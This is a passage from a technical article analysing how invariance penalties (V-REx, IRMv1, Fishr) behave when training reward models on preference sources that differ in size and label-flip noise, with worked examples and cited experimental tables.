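|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training, 15 pairs from A for each from B | 1.27 | 0.501 | 0.883 | 1.265 |
| Mean of the source risks, λ = 0 | 0.62 | 0.555 | 0.740 | 0.926 |
| V-REx, λ = 10 | 0.21 | 0.635 | 0.699 | 0.763 |

V-REx lowers B's risk by 0.184 compared with pooled training, but equal weighting alone accounts for 0.143 of that. A reader who saw only the first and last rows would credit the penalty with the whole improvement.

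The control, in the middle row, keeps the source weights and sampling the same and sets λ to zero. Qiao and Low use this objective as their baseline and call it environment-balanced ERM.

Equal weighting helps here because the small source lacks the length cue. If the sizes were reversed, pooled training would give a length bonus of only 0.08, and equal weighting would raise it to 0.62.

Equal weighting also wastes data when the sources agree. If A and B follow the same true reward and their pairs are equally informative, equal weighting makes the variance of an estimated reward weight 4.3 times as large as pooled training does. Pooled training would reach the same variance with about 18,750 of the 80,000 pairs.

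A dataset's size is a poor guide to its usefulness. Shen and colleagues found that a reward model trained on 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, outperformed one trained on 140,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Neither weighting sources by size nor weighting them equally is right in general.

### Reweighting in preference experiments

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) includes the control. Its method applies the idea of group DRO to direct preference optimisation by raising the weight, during training, of groups with high accumulated losses. The paper therefore tests a worst-case objective on a preference loss, and its results are not direct evidence about V-REx, IRMv1 or Fishr.

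The synthetic task has 300 preference pairs from two groups, whose rewards are linear in four features. The size experiment gives one group 20% of the pairs and the other 80%, or about 60 and 240, and draws the responses in the same way for both. It compares ordinary training, training with each pair's loss weighted inversely to its group's size, and the robust method, averaging results over 20 random seeds. It also repeats the comparison with identity preference optimisation, which uses a squared loss.

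The robust method had the lowest loss on the worse-off group, but its loss was only slightly lower than simple reweighting's. In a variant where both groups had the same features, the robust method slightly beat reweighting under the logistic loss and exactly matched it under the squared loss. Ramesh and colleagues expected this, since the groups were equally difficult and differed only in size. When the groups also differed in which responses they compared, the robust method clearly beat reweighting.

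Ramesh and colleagues' test on real opinions is harder to interpret. They trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. The robust method improved the worst group's loss and accuracy over ordinary training, but this test had no reweighting control. The two worst groups, apparently Egypt and Japan, were among the three largest, so a lack of data probably didn't cause their poor results. Ramesh and colleagues report that the model already did poorly on those groups before preference training.

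Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, measured how reweighting affects reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. They simulated users with common preferences and users with rare ones in two datasets, and multiplied the loss on the second group's pairs by 1.1, 1.2 or 1.3. The comparison below uses the same personalised reward model with and without this reweighting.

| Dataset and users | Without reweighting | With reweighting |
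|---|---|---|
| Personal-LLM, rare preferences | 70.3% | 73.3% |
| Personal-LLM, common preferences | 89.3% | 90.1% |
| DSP, rare preferences | 69.7% | 72.7% |
| DSP, common preferences | 78.4% | 76.4% |

A weight of at most 1.3 was enough to raise accuracy for rare preferences by three points. Users with these preferences made up 15% of each population, so giving them the same total weight as the other users would have required a factor of about 5.7. A model trained with an invariance penalty on such data would have to beat the reweighted model for its gain to count as evidence for the penalty.

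### Noise that looks like a risk gap

The developer usually computes a penalty from a batch of perhaps 128 pairs. If the batch reflects the sources' relative sizes, it contains 120 pairs from A and 8 from B. The average loss over 8 pairs is a poor estimate of B's risk, and V-REx squares the error.

Let s_e be the standard deviation of the loss among pairs from source e, and n_e the number of its pairs in the batch. The measured risk equals R_e plus an error with mean zero and variance s_e²/n_e. The variance across sources is the mean of the squared risks minus the square of their mean, and the errors inflate both terms:

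- The mean of the squared risks rises by (1/m) × the sum of s_e²/n_e.
- The square of the mean risk rises by (1/m²) × the same sum.

The expected V-REx penalty therefore exceeds the true one by

(m − 1)/m² × the sum over sources of s_e²/n_e.

With two sources and a loss standard deviation of 0.5 in each, the excess is

1/4 × (0.25/120 + 0.25/8) = 0.0083.

A true risk gap of 0.1 would give a penalty of only 0.0025. The 8 pairs from B account for 94% of the excess. With 64 pairs from each source, the excess falls to 0.0020. The best number of pairs from each source e is proportional to s_e, the standard deviation of losses within that source, so an even split is best when s_e is the same for every source.

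This excess affects training because it depends on the model. A reward model can lower it by shrinking all rewards towards zero, which makes the losses within each source more alike. Suppose two sources are identical, and the correct response wins 80% of pairs in each. If the model gives correct responses a reward bonus s, the true V-REx penalty is zero for any s, and the expected loss is lowest at s = 1.39. The two possible losses on a pair differ by s, so s_e² is 0.16s² and the excess penalty in a 120-to-8 batch is 0.0053s². At λ = 100, the bonus that minimises the expected objective is 0.23. With an even split, it is 0.61. Both models still rank 80% of pairs correctly, but V-REx has shrunk their rewards even though the sources do not differ.

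The developer can estimate the excess from the loss variances in the same batch and subtract it from the penalty. This corrects the penalty on average but leaves it noisy, because the measured risk gap still has a standard error of 0.18.

Splitting a batch across several processors can worsen the problem if each computes its own penalty. A random group of 16 pairs has a 36% chance of containing none from B, in which case the penalty for that group is undefined.

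### Squared slopes and squared variances

IRMv1 squares each source's slope, so it has the same problem. If t_e is the standard deviation of −Δ·σ(−Δ) among pairs from source e, squaring the batch average adds t_e²/n_e to the expected squared slope. The IRMv1 penalty is then too large by

(1/m) × the sum over sources of t_e²/n_e.

The same bias appears wherever a method squares a noisy gradient. *Unfolding without Iterations, Adversaries, or Surrogates* (2026) notes that the bias is proportional to the variance of the gradient noise, and removes this bias by multiplying gradients from separate parts of the batch. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) uses two half-batches in the same way to measure gradient sizes in language model training.

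The two-batch estimate that Arjovsky and colleagues use for IRMv1 works the same way. Each batch gives the true slope plus an error independent of the other batch's, so the expected product of the two estimates is the true slope squared.

The correction adds noise. For a calibrated model in which every pair has a margin of 2 or −2, t_e² is 0.42 and the true penalty is zero. With only 4 pairs from B in each half, the corrected penalty has a standard deviation of about 0.053, while the pooled length bonus in the first example had an IRMv1 penalty of only 0.0086. Reducing the standard deviation to half of that penalty would require averaging over about 150 batches. Averaging the products of all distinct pairs of examples, instead of only those across the two halves, reduces the noise from B by about a quarter.

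The corrected penalty can also be negative. Chen and colleagues describe this as a problem for their adaptive optimiser, which is designed for penalties of at least zero. They propose two heuristics, which worked in their experiments but cannot guarantee a non-negative estimate. Replacing negative values with zero brings back some of the bias.

Fishr needs more pairs because it compares the variances of gradients. The noise in a measured variance depends on the fourth powers of the gradients, and the penalty squares the difference between two such measurements. If two pairs have feature differences of equal size, the one ranked incorrectly by a margin of 2 has a gradient whose fourth power is about 3,000 times that of the one ranked correctly by the same margin. In the calibrated example, estimating a source's average loss with a standard error of 10% takes about 315 pairs, and estimating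 its gradient variance equally well takes about 550.

Rare features make this worse. If the two responses differ in bold text in only 10% of B's pairs, a batch with 8 pairs from B has a 43% chance of containing no such pair. The measured gradient variance for the weight on bold text is then zero, whatever the true variance. V-REx can still use the losses from all eight pairs.

The next table gives the expected penalties for the same calibrated model when the two sources are identical, assuming one feature whose value differs by 2 within every pair. The true penalties are all zero.

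| Penalty | 120 pairs from A, 8 from B | 64 pairs from each |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| IRMv1, slope from one batch squared | 0.028 | 0.007 |
| Fishr | 0.034 | 0.008 |

The rows have different units, so values can be compared only within a row. An even split removes more than three quarters of the excess for all three penalties. Fishr's moving average also reduces the noise by combining batches. The half-batch product would also work for V-REx and Fishr if applied to each source's deviation from the mean.

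### A penalty weight derived from the number of sources

For its standard deviation penalty, *Risk Variance Penalization* also derives a rule for setting λ. The rule treats the training sources as a random sample from a larger population of sources. The mean training risk plus a multiple of the standard deviation is then an upper confidence limit for the population's average risk. To reach a given confidence level, the developer sets

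λ = (the normal quantile for that level) / √m.

For 97.5% confidence, λ is 1.96/√3 = 1.13 with three sources and 0.98 with four.

The paper tested the rule on two image collections with four domains each, training on three at a time and measuring accuracy on the worst of the four at the best point in training. Averaged over the choice of training domains, accuracy on PACS was 87.0%, compared with 86.2% for pooled training and 86.7% for group DRO. On VLCS, it was 73.1%, compared with 72.9% for pooled training. These differences are small compared with the variation between repeated runs. The rule gives a reasonable default, but the exact value of λ made little difference, since λ = 10 also gave 87.0% on PACS. Raising λ to 100 lowered accuracy there to 83.5%.

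However, the derivation assumes that the developer knows every source's risk exactly, so it accounts for having few sources but not for having few pairs in one of them. Taking the square root does not remove the resulting noise. In the 120-to-8 batch with a loss standard deviation of 0.5, two identical sources give an expected penalty of about 0.073, roughly what a real risk gap of 0.15 would give.

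The paper's finite-sample theorem does depend on the smallest source. It links the standard deviation penalty to a worst case over source weightings if the smallest source has more than 16M²/σ_r² examples, where M is the largest possible loss and σ_r² is the variance of the risk across the population of sources. For a reward model with margins between −2 and 2 and a σ_r² of 0.0025, that is about 29,000 pairs, more than source B has. The theorem also needs many sources. With only four, it guarantees the result with probability below 0.1%, however large the sources are.

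### How much data IRM needs

Ahuja and colleagues analyse how many examples IRM needs in total. In their version, a model is acceptable if its IRM penalty is at most ε, and IRM picks the acceptable model with the lowest risk. They choose from a finite set of H candidate models. With probability at least 1 − δ, pooled training comes within ν of the lowest possible risk if the number of examples exceeds

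(8L²/ν²) × log(2H/δ),

where L is the largest possible loss. For IRM to do the same among acceptable models, the number must exceed

max(16L′⁴/κ², 8L²/ν²) × log(4H/δ).

L′ is the largest possible derivative of the loss with respect to the dummy scale, and κ is the smallest distance between any candidate model's penalty and the limit ε. The extra term ensures that the sample does not put a model on the wrong side of ε.

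These bounds hold for cross-entropy as well as squared error, so they cover the Bradley–Terry loss. If margins lie between −2 and 2, L′ is 1.76. Since κ cannot exceed ε, a tolerance of 0.01 then requires at least 1.5 million pairs, before including the logarithm. Allowing margins up to 4 multiplies this by 25. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, and much less data may be enough in practice, but the amount it requires to measure the penalty grows quickly with larger rewards.

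The bounds depend on the total number of examples, so one large source can satisfy them almost alone. The imbalance does affect the penalty, because Ahuja and colleagues weight each source's squared slope by its share of the data, whereas the usual IRMv1 penalty weights the sources equally. If B holds one sixteenth of the pairs, its squared slope could be as large as 16ε without exceeding the limit, compared with 2ε if the sources were the same size.

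Their result for recovering the invariant predictor also requires the sources to differ more when one is much larger. It covers linear models with squared error and assumes that the sources differ enough to rule out every other solution. The required difference is inversely proportional to the smallest source's share, so going from an even split between two sources to 15 to 1 raises it by a factor of eight. Under these assumptions, IRM can come within a squared distance ε of the invariant predictor with a number of examples proportional to 1/ε², while pooled training remains biased even with unlimited data.

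The experiments on Colored MNIST varied the total from 1,000 to 60,000 images but divided them equally between the two training domains, so they do not show what happens when one domain has a small fraction of the images. With this equal split, IRM beat pooled training whenever the colour cue arose from the label, the label noise, or a mixture of both. When the cue came from the label noise, IRM did only slightly better than guessing, with a test error of 45%, compared with 70% for pooled training.

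### When the model memorises the small source

Splitting each batch evenly between A and B reduces the bias of the penalties but repeats the smaller source more often. A run of 625 batches of 128 uses 80,000 pairs, the total number in A and B. With an even split, the model sees only about half of A's pairs but sees each pair from B eight times on average, so it may fit B by memorizing individual pairs.

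An argument by Qiao and Low suggests why a small dataset encourages this. They study linear classifiers with enough features to fit every training example. Such a classifier can rely on a spurious feature and still reach almost zero training loss by memorising the exceptions. If the labels are clean and the spurious feature works for 80% of examples, a dataset of 5,000 has 1,000 exceptions and one of 75,000 has 15,000. Memorising 1,000 takes smaller weights, and gradient descent tends to find the solution with the smallest weights, so it is more likely to rely on the spurious feature when the dataset is small. Their theorem covers pooled training on one dataset, so it does not predict what happens when a model trains on a small source and a large one together.

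V-REx measures a source's difficulty by its training risk, so a memorised source appears easy even if the model does poorly on new pairs from it. Suppose B's training risk has fallen to 0.05, but its risk on new pairs is 0.70. A's training risk is 0.50, and its risk on new pairs is 0.52. The table shows the gradient weights at λ = 10, before division by the number of sources.

| Risks used in the V-REx weights | Weight on A | Weight on B |
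|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 5.5 | −3.5 |
| New pairs | −0.8 | 2.8 |

V-REx pushes the model to do worse on B because B has the lower training loss, even though B is the source the model has failed to learn. Raising B's training loss would narrow the measured gap between the sources without improving the model's predictions on new pairs from B. The large weight on A can also lead the model to memorise A.

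IRMv1's failure is harder to notice. Once the model has memorised B, B's slope is close to zero and adds almost nothing to the penalty. With two sources, that leaves only A's slope, which is zero for the best model for A even if that model relies on length. The penalty therefore no longer exposes the length cue by comparing A with B.

The V-REx and Fishr penalties can still be positive at this stage, because A has higher losses and more varied gradients than B. They too usually fall close to zero once the model has also memorised A.

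Held-out pairs would reveal the memorisation, and even B has enough pairs to hold some out. If the losses have a standard deviation of 0.5, holding out 500 of B's 5,000 pairs gives a risk estimate with a standard error of about 0.02. That is precise enough to distinguish a risk of 0.05 from one of 0.70, and usually to detect a gap of 0.1 between sources.

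## What happens when label noise differs between sources?

Some recorded preferences are the reverse of the true ones because an annotator clicked the wrong button or stopped paying attention, or because a bug swapped the two responses. Shen and colleagues model these errors as flips, which exchange the preferred and rejected responses with a fixed probability ε, the flip rate. Flips differ from disagreement over close calls, since more careful annotators would make fewer flips but would still split evenly over two equally good responses.

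Label flips can be common in one dataset and rare in another. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. Wu also had 50 people choose between pairs of responses from HH-RLHF and then justify some of their choices. In 200 trials, the justification page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and in 91% of these trials they didn't notice. Their original choices agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, though close calls alone could explain much of the disagreement.

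Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags suspicious labels, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39.0% of HH-RLHF and 47.8% of SHP. Cleanlab can also flag close calls and labels that are merely hard to predict, so these figures don't measure how many labels were reversed. If annotators had reversed nearly half of SHP's labels at random, the dataset would contain almost no signal, yet Pukdee and colleagues trained a reward head on SHP that ranked 78.4% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly. Still, the figures suggest that label quality varies a great deal between datasets that developers might pool.

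### Noise in a linear model

The V-REx paper contains an experiment on this problem, with a numerical target instead of preferences. It uses linear tasks that Arjovsky and colleagues designed, in which some inputs are causes of the target Y and others are effects of it. With one cause X₁, one effect X₂ and all coefficients set to 1 for simplicity, the data follow

X₁ = N₁, Y = X₁ + N_Y, X₂ = Y + N₂,

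where N₁, N_Y and N₂ are independent noise terms with mean zero and variances V₁, V_Y and V₂. A model that predicts b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ has an average squared error of

(b₁ + b₂ − 1)²V₁ + (b₂ − 1)²V_Y + b₂²V₂.

If only V₂, the noise in the effect, differs between domains, the errors can be equal only if b₂ = 0, and the best remaining choice is b₁ = 1. This is the causal model, which V-REx is meant to find. If only V_Y, the noise in the target, differs, equal errors require b₂ = 1, and the best choice is then b₁ = 0. In this case V-REx selects a model that ignores the cause and predicts the target from its effect, so its predictions get worse in domains where the effect is noisier.

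The causal model fails V-REx's test because its error is V_Y, which might be 1 in one domain and 4 in another. It passes IRM's test because N_Y has mean zero, so the expected value of Y given X₁, which is the best predictor under squared error, is X₁ in every domain. The model that uses only the effect fails IRM's test because the best coefficient on X₂ changes with V_Y. With V₁ = V₂ = 1, the coefficient is 2/3 when V_Y is 1 and 5/6 when V_Y is 4.

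*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports the average squared difference between the learned weights and the true causal weights, which are zero for the effects. The results below are for tasks without hidden confounders.

| Noise that differs between domains | Method | Error in the weights on causes | Error in the weights on effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the effects | IRM | 0.001 | 0.001 |
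| In the effects | V-REx | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| In the target | IRM | 0.005 | 0.103 |
| In the target | V-REx | 0.039 | 19.15 |

In a harder version, where each input mixes causes and effects, the error with noise in the target was 0.04 for IRM and 7.8 for V-REx. The experiment only partly supports the algebra. V-REx put large weights on the effects, as predicted, but its weights on the causes stayed near their true values instead of falling to zero.

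These results support IRMv1 as the safer penalty for noisy preference sources only if the noise leaves the expected label unchanged. Label flips change the expected label, so the results don't support choosing IRMv1 when sources contain flipped preferences.

### Flips change the expected label

A preference label has only two values, so its expected value is simply a probability, and any noise that makes the label less predictable must move that probability towards one half. Suppose an annotator's choice follows the Bradley–Terry model, and a flip with probability ε then reverses the record. If Δ is the difference in true reward, the dataset marks the better response as preferred with probability

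(1 − ε)·σ(Δ) + ε·(1 − σ(Δ)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)·σ(Δ).

The better response still wins more often than not as long as ε is below one half, so flips preserve the true ranking. They change the reward difference that best fits the labels, which is the log-odds of this probability:

| True difference in reward | Best fit with no flips | Best fit at ε = 0.1 | Best fit at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
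| 2 | 2 | 1.42 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.05 | 0.81 |
| Very large | Very large | 2.20 | 0.85 |

The true reward is therefore no longer the best predictor in either noisy source, and the best predictor differs between the two. If the true reward difference is 2 in every pair, a model that outputs the true rewards has an IRMv1 slope of 0.15 at a flip rate of 0.1 and 0.46 at a flip rate of 0.3. IRMv1 penalizes the true reward here because flipped labels make it overconfident, whereas close calls added no penalty because the true reward is calibrated on them.

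Rescaling the rewards separately in each source would not fully fix this, because label flips compress large reward differences more than small ones. At ε = 0.3, doubling the true difference from 2 to 4 raises the best-fitting difference by less than a third.

In another model, noise only rescales the reward. Sun and colleagues simulate annotators who choose the better response with probability σ(kΔ), where k measures their reliability. They make most of their mistakes on close pairs and almost none on clear ones. The best-fitting reward in a source is then k times the true reward. If k differs between sources, the true reward again fails the IRM condition, although scaling the reward by one factor per source would fix this.

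Pan and colleagues split the expected loss on noisy labels into the loss against the true label, weighted by 1 − ε, and the loss against the wrong label, weighted by ε. For a preference pair, reversing the label changes the margin from Δ to −Δ, which adds Δ to the Bradley–Terry loss. A constant flip rate ε therefore raises a source's risk by ε times the model's average margin on the unflipped pairs. A good model has large margins, so its risks differ widely between sources with different flip rates. Training with V-REx can close that gap by producing a model with smaller margins, or one that has little to do with the true preference.

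### A length cue that looks invariant

Suppose that quality decides the true preference in every pair, and that the two responses in a pair always differ in length. Labels flip with probability 0.1 in source A and 0.3 in source B, regardless of quality and length. The better response is also the longer one in 68.75% of pairs from A and 87.5% of pairs from B.

The recorded label favours the longer response when the longer response is better and no flip occurs, or when it is worse and a flip does occur. The shares are

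A: 0.6875 × 0.9 + 0.3125 × 0.1 = 0.65,

B: 0.875 × 0.7 + 0.125 × 0.3 = 0.65.

Quality matches the recorded label in 90% of pairs from A and 70% of pairs from B. Judged by the labels, length is the stable feature and quality is the unstable one. The same is true under the exact IRM condition, because the same length bonus is best in both sources, while the best quality bonus is 2.20 in A and 0.85 in B.

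Compare a model that uses only quality with one that uses only length, where each feature difference is 1 or −1. If the quality model gives every pair a margin of size M, its risk in a source with flip rate ε is

log(1 + exp(−M)) + εM.

The average flip rate is 0.2, so pooled training sets M to ln 4 = 1.39. The length model uses the same formula with 0.35 in place of ε in both sources, so its best margin is ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62.

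| | Quality only | Length only |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the margins | 1.39 | 0.62 |
| Risk in A | 0.362 | 0.647 |
| Risk in B | 0.639 | 0.647 |
| V-REx penalty | 0.0192 | 0 |
| IRMv1 penalty | 0.0192 | 0 |
| Fishr penalty | 0.0070 | 0.0031 |
| Truly better response ranked higher, A and B | 100% and 100% | 68.75% and 87.5% |

All three penalties favour length. The quality column has the same risks as the earlier example, where the correct response won 90% of pairs in one source and 70% in the other. It is impossible to tell from the labels alone whether a feature has become less useful or the annotators less careful.

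Under V-REx, the quality model has the lower objective at smaller λ, because shrinking its margins reduces the gap between the risks. The length model has the lower objective once λ passes about 37 (a β of about 74 in the V-REx paper's scaling), by which point M has fallen to 0.31. Under IRMv1, this switch happens earlier, at a λ of about 9. The quality model is underconfident in A and overconfident in B, which gives a squared slope of 0.019 in each source, and shrinking M makes the underconfidence in A worse.

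Both features feed the reward head, so the Fishr penalty covers both weights even if the model uses only one. In the quality model, the gradient variance for the quality weight is 0.09 in A and 0.21 in B, and for the length weight it is 0.099 and 0.214. In the length model, the variance for the length weight is 0.2275 in both sources, so the penalty of 0.0031 comes entirely from the unused quality weight, whose variances are 0.109 and 0.220. Fishr favours the length model over the quality model once λ exceeds about 38. The version of Fishr that does not subtract the mean gradient looked safer in the first length example, but it does worse here, with a penalty of 0.0072 for the quality model and exactly zero for the length model.

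A real reward model can combine the two features instead of using only one, but this does not solve the problem for quality. The next table shows the bonuses that minimise the V-REx objective.

| λ | Quality bonus | Length bonus | Truly better response ranked higher, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | −0.18 | 100% and 100% |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 100% and 100% |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 69% and 88% |
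| Tending to infinity | 0 | 0.62 | 69% and 88% |

Without a penalty, the model gives length a small negative weight, because the pairs in which the longer response is better come disproportionately from the noisier source. As λ grows, weight moves from quality to length. Above a λ of about 19, length outweighs quality, and the model scores the longer response higher whenever the two conflict. The only models with equal risks in A and B are those with no quality bonus. IRMv1 also favors models with no quality bonus, since its penalty is zero only for a constant reward and for a length bonus of 0.62 alone.

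Relying on length does harm when longer responses are no longer usually better. In a new source with clean labels, where the better response is longer in only 20% of pairs, the length model has a risk of 0.926, compared with 0.223 for the quality model.

In this example, length matches the labels equally often in both sources, which would be a coincidence in practice, but the match need not be exact. If the longer response won 68% of recorded preferences in A and 62% in B, V-REx would still select the length model over the quality model once λ passed about 58. The example does require length to track quality more closely in the noisier source. If the better response were longer in 68.75% of pairs from both sources, label flips would reduce length's match with the labels to 65% in A and 57.5% in B, and length would no longer look stable.

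Noise in the inputs can also make the penalties fail. Jin and colleagues add Gaussian noise to both features of the two-feature problem in which IRMv1 had relied too heavily on the spurious feature. The noise has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01 in one training environment, and mean 0.1 and variance 0.02 in the other. As λ tends to infinity, IRMv1 and V-REx both predict zero for every input, with a loss of 0.50, compared with 0.18 for the best invariant predictor. IRMv1 does this only when λ is above 40 million. Preference pairs reduce the problem somewhat, because a shift that affects both responses equally cancels when one response's features are subtracted from the other's, but differences in noise variance remain.

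### The same noise in every source

The case for the penalties looks better when every source has the same flip rate. Qiao and Low study this setting and argue that noise makes models trained on pooled data rely more on spurious features, and that invariance penalties counteract this effect.

With unlimited data, pooled training has no such problem. As long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, the best predictor on noisy labels still makes the same classifications as the best predictor on clean ones. The problem in Qiao and Low's theory comes from memorisation, as it did for small datasets. A linear classifier that fits every training example must memorise only the flips if it relies on the true feature. If it relies on a spurious feature that agrees with the true label in a share γ of n examples, it must memorise a share 1 − γ + (2γ − 1)ε. The true feature therefore saves

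n(1 − γ)(1 − 2ε)

memorised examples, a number that shrinks as the noise grows. Because gradient descent favours small weights, it prefers the spurious feature if using the true one costs more weight than these savings are worth.

In the quality-and-length example, with 5,000 pairs in each source, a model that relies on length must memorise 1,750 pairs in either source. A model that relies on quality must memorise 500 pairs in A and 1,500 in B. Relying on quality therefore saves 1,250 memorised pairs in A, the cleaner source, but only 250 in B. The theorem covers one dataset at a time, but it suggests that training mainly on B would do little to favour quality over length if length were easier to represent.

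Qiao and Low trace the resistance of IRMv1 to its gradient. For a single preference pair, their formula multiplies the ordinary gradient by

1 − 2λΔ·σ(−Δ)·(1 − Δ·σ(Δ)).

At λ = 100, this factor is negative for margins between about 0.01 and 1.26. To memorise a flipped pair, the model would have to raise the pair's margin through this range, but the penalty pushes the margin back down. For V-REx, they suggest that unlearning low-risk sources also undoes memorisation.

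The IRMv1 argument assumes that a source contains only one pair. The actual penalty squares the average slope over a source, so a memorised flip can offset errors on other pairs. Complete memorisation also brings both the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties close to zero, so training could still end there. Qiao and Low trained networks on Colored MNIST for 20,000 steps with 25% of labels flipped. Networks with a strong IRMv1 or V-REx penalty did not memorise the flips severely, while those trained with pooling or group DRO did. In runs of 5,000 steps, pooled training was competitive with both penalties when there was almost no noise, but fell further behind as the noise increased.

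The advantage largely disappeared on real images. Qiao and Low fine-tuned a pretrained network on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading cue to the type of bird, and on CelebA, where gender is a misleading cue to hair colour. They flipped 10% of the training labels and measured accuracy on the worst group. The first two rows use two environments that differ in how common the exceptions to the cue are. In the last two rows, each combination of label and cue is its own environment.

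| Dataset | Pooled training | IRMv1 | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, two environments | 64.6% | 63.3% | 66.6% |
| CelebA, two environments | 65.4% | 62.4% | 69.9% |
| Waterbirds, one environment per group | 61.4% | 58.8% | 59.2% |
| CelebA, one environment per group | 63.1% | 59.3% | 60.2% |

V-REx beat pooled training in two of the four comparisons, and IRMv1 lost all four. Both rarely matched pooled training on four image datasets whose domains differ in style or location. On OfficeHome with 10% noise, for example, accuracy was 62.2% for pooled training, 61.2% for IRMv1 and 60.6% for V-REx.

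Qiao and Low offer several explanations. A pretrained network needs fewer training steps, which leaves less time to memorise noise. The misleading cue may not be easier to learn than the true one. The environments may also be too similar, since in the first two rows the strength of the cue differs between them by less than two percentage points, compared with ten in Colored MNIST. The first explanation probably applies to reward models too, because they start from pretrained language models and often see each pair only once. If so, a penalty that works by preventing memorisation would have little memorisation to prevent. All of these experiments used the same flip rate in every environment, so none tests the situation in which length came to look invariant.

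### Flips in reward model training

Reward models are surprisingly robust to flipped labels when measured by accuracy. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels in each of four datasets and compared accuracy on the evaluation set with and without these added flips. The table shows the share of the accuracy without them that each model kept.

| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
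|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

These shares make the noisy models look slightly better than they are, because guessing already gives an accuracy of 50%. A model whose accuracy fell from 70% to chance would still keep 71% of its original accuracy. The Llama 2 result on HH-RLHF may therefore be a serious loss, though most of the other losses are mild.

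As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the model's predicted probabilities changed much more than its rankings. The probability it gave the preferred response moved towards 0.5, as the Bradley–Terry model with flips predicts. At a flip rate of 0.3, even the clearest pair has only a 70% chance of a correct label. The shift was faster for HH-RLHF and LMSYS than for the other two datasets. They suggest that the original HH-RLHF labels may already have been noisier. All three penalties depend on the model's confidence as well as its rankings, so noise can disturb them well before a developer sees any drop in accuracy.

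Wu measured the same divergence at more flip rates by training two Bradley–Terry reward models on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF. Flipping 10% of labels lowered pairwise accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average margin on test pairs halved at a flip rate of about 16% for the model with 86 million parameters and about 33% for the one with 2 billion. If a model is calibrated both before and after the flips, its average margin should halve at a flip rate of 25% or lower, and the larger the margins, the lower that rate. The smaller model fits this prediction, but the larger model's margin halved at a higher flip rate than predicted, so its rewards did not simply track the label probabilities.

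The reward models with smaller margins also made worse choices. Wu used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt and scored the picks with the model trained on unflipped labels. The benefit of picking shrank as the flip rate rose and vanished at 50%, even though every reward model scored its own picks higher as the number of candidates grew.

Noise also seems to have increased the models' reliance on length. The correlation between length and reward was 0.16 without added flips, 0.22 with 10% or 20% of labels flipped, and 0.29 with 30%. Random flips weaken the link between the label and every feature alike, so they should not favour length by themselves. The result agrees with Qiao and Low's claim that noise favours easy cues. However, Wu's models saw each pair only once, so memorisation is unlikely to be the cause.

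Sun and colleagues compared Bradley–Terry reward models with ordinary classifiers that predict from a single response whether it won its comparison. They varied the reliability of simulated annotators so that between 5% and 38% of labels favored the worse response. That percentage includes disagreement over responses of similar quality, so it is not a flip rate. The Bradley–Terry models outperformed the classifiers when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong, but their performance fell more as errors increased.

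A constant flip rate is a simplification. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the chance of a flip depends on the content and on how the two responses compare. Wu found that reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that close pairs have nearly random labels anyway. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares several methods for learning from noisy preferences. None recovered the direction of the true reward when flips depended on the features of the pair and the flip rate reached 40%.

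Flips of this kind can create a spurious cue by themselves. Pan and colleagues mention language-model judges that favour verbose but incorrect answers. Suppose that quality and length are unrelated, and that the judge for source A reverses the label on 40% of the pairs in which the worse response is longer but makes no other errors. The longer response then wins 70% of recorded preferences in A. If the judge for source B makes no errors, the longer response wins 50% there. This difference makes the length cue detectable, but the share of labels that match quality differs by the same amount, from 80% in A to 100% in B. The risks are equal only if the model gives quality and length the same bonus. A heavy V-REx penalty therefore pushes the margin towards zero on every pair in which the better response is shorter. Pooled training gives those pairs a margin of 1.39 in favour of the better response,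 while V-REx at λ = 100 leaves 0.07.

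## Can the penalties be corrected for source-specific noise?

All three penalties can favour length over quality when annotators flip 10% of labels in source A and 30% in source B. A developer who knew each source's noise rate could try to correct for it before comparing the sources.

### Subtracting each source's risk floor

In the quality-and-length example, no model can reach a risk below 0.325 in A or 0.611 in B, because the flips are random. A developer could subtract these floors and apply V-REx to the excess risks. With margins of ln 4 = 1.39, the quality model's risks are 0.362 and 0.639, a gap of 0.277, but its excess risks are 0.037 and 0.028, a gap of 0.009. The length model has a risk of 0.647 in both sources, so its excess risks are 0.322 and 0.037, and V-REx now penalises length.

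The floor estimates don't have to be exact. Quality still has the lower penalty as long as the estimated gap between the floors is above 0.139, about half the true gap. Subtracting the floors doesn't change IRMv1 or Fishr, because both are computed from gradients and the gradient of a constant is zero.

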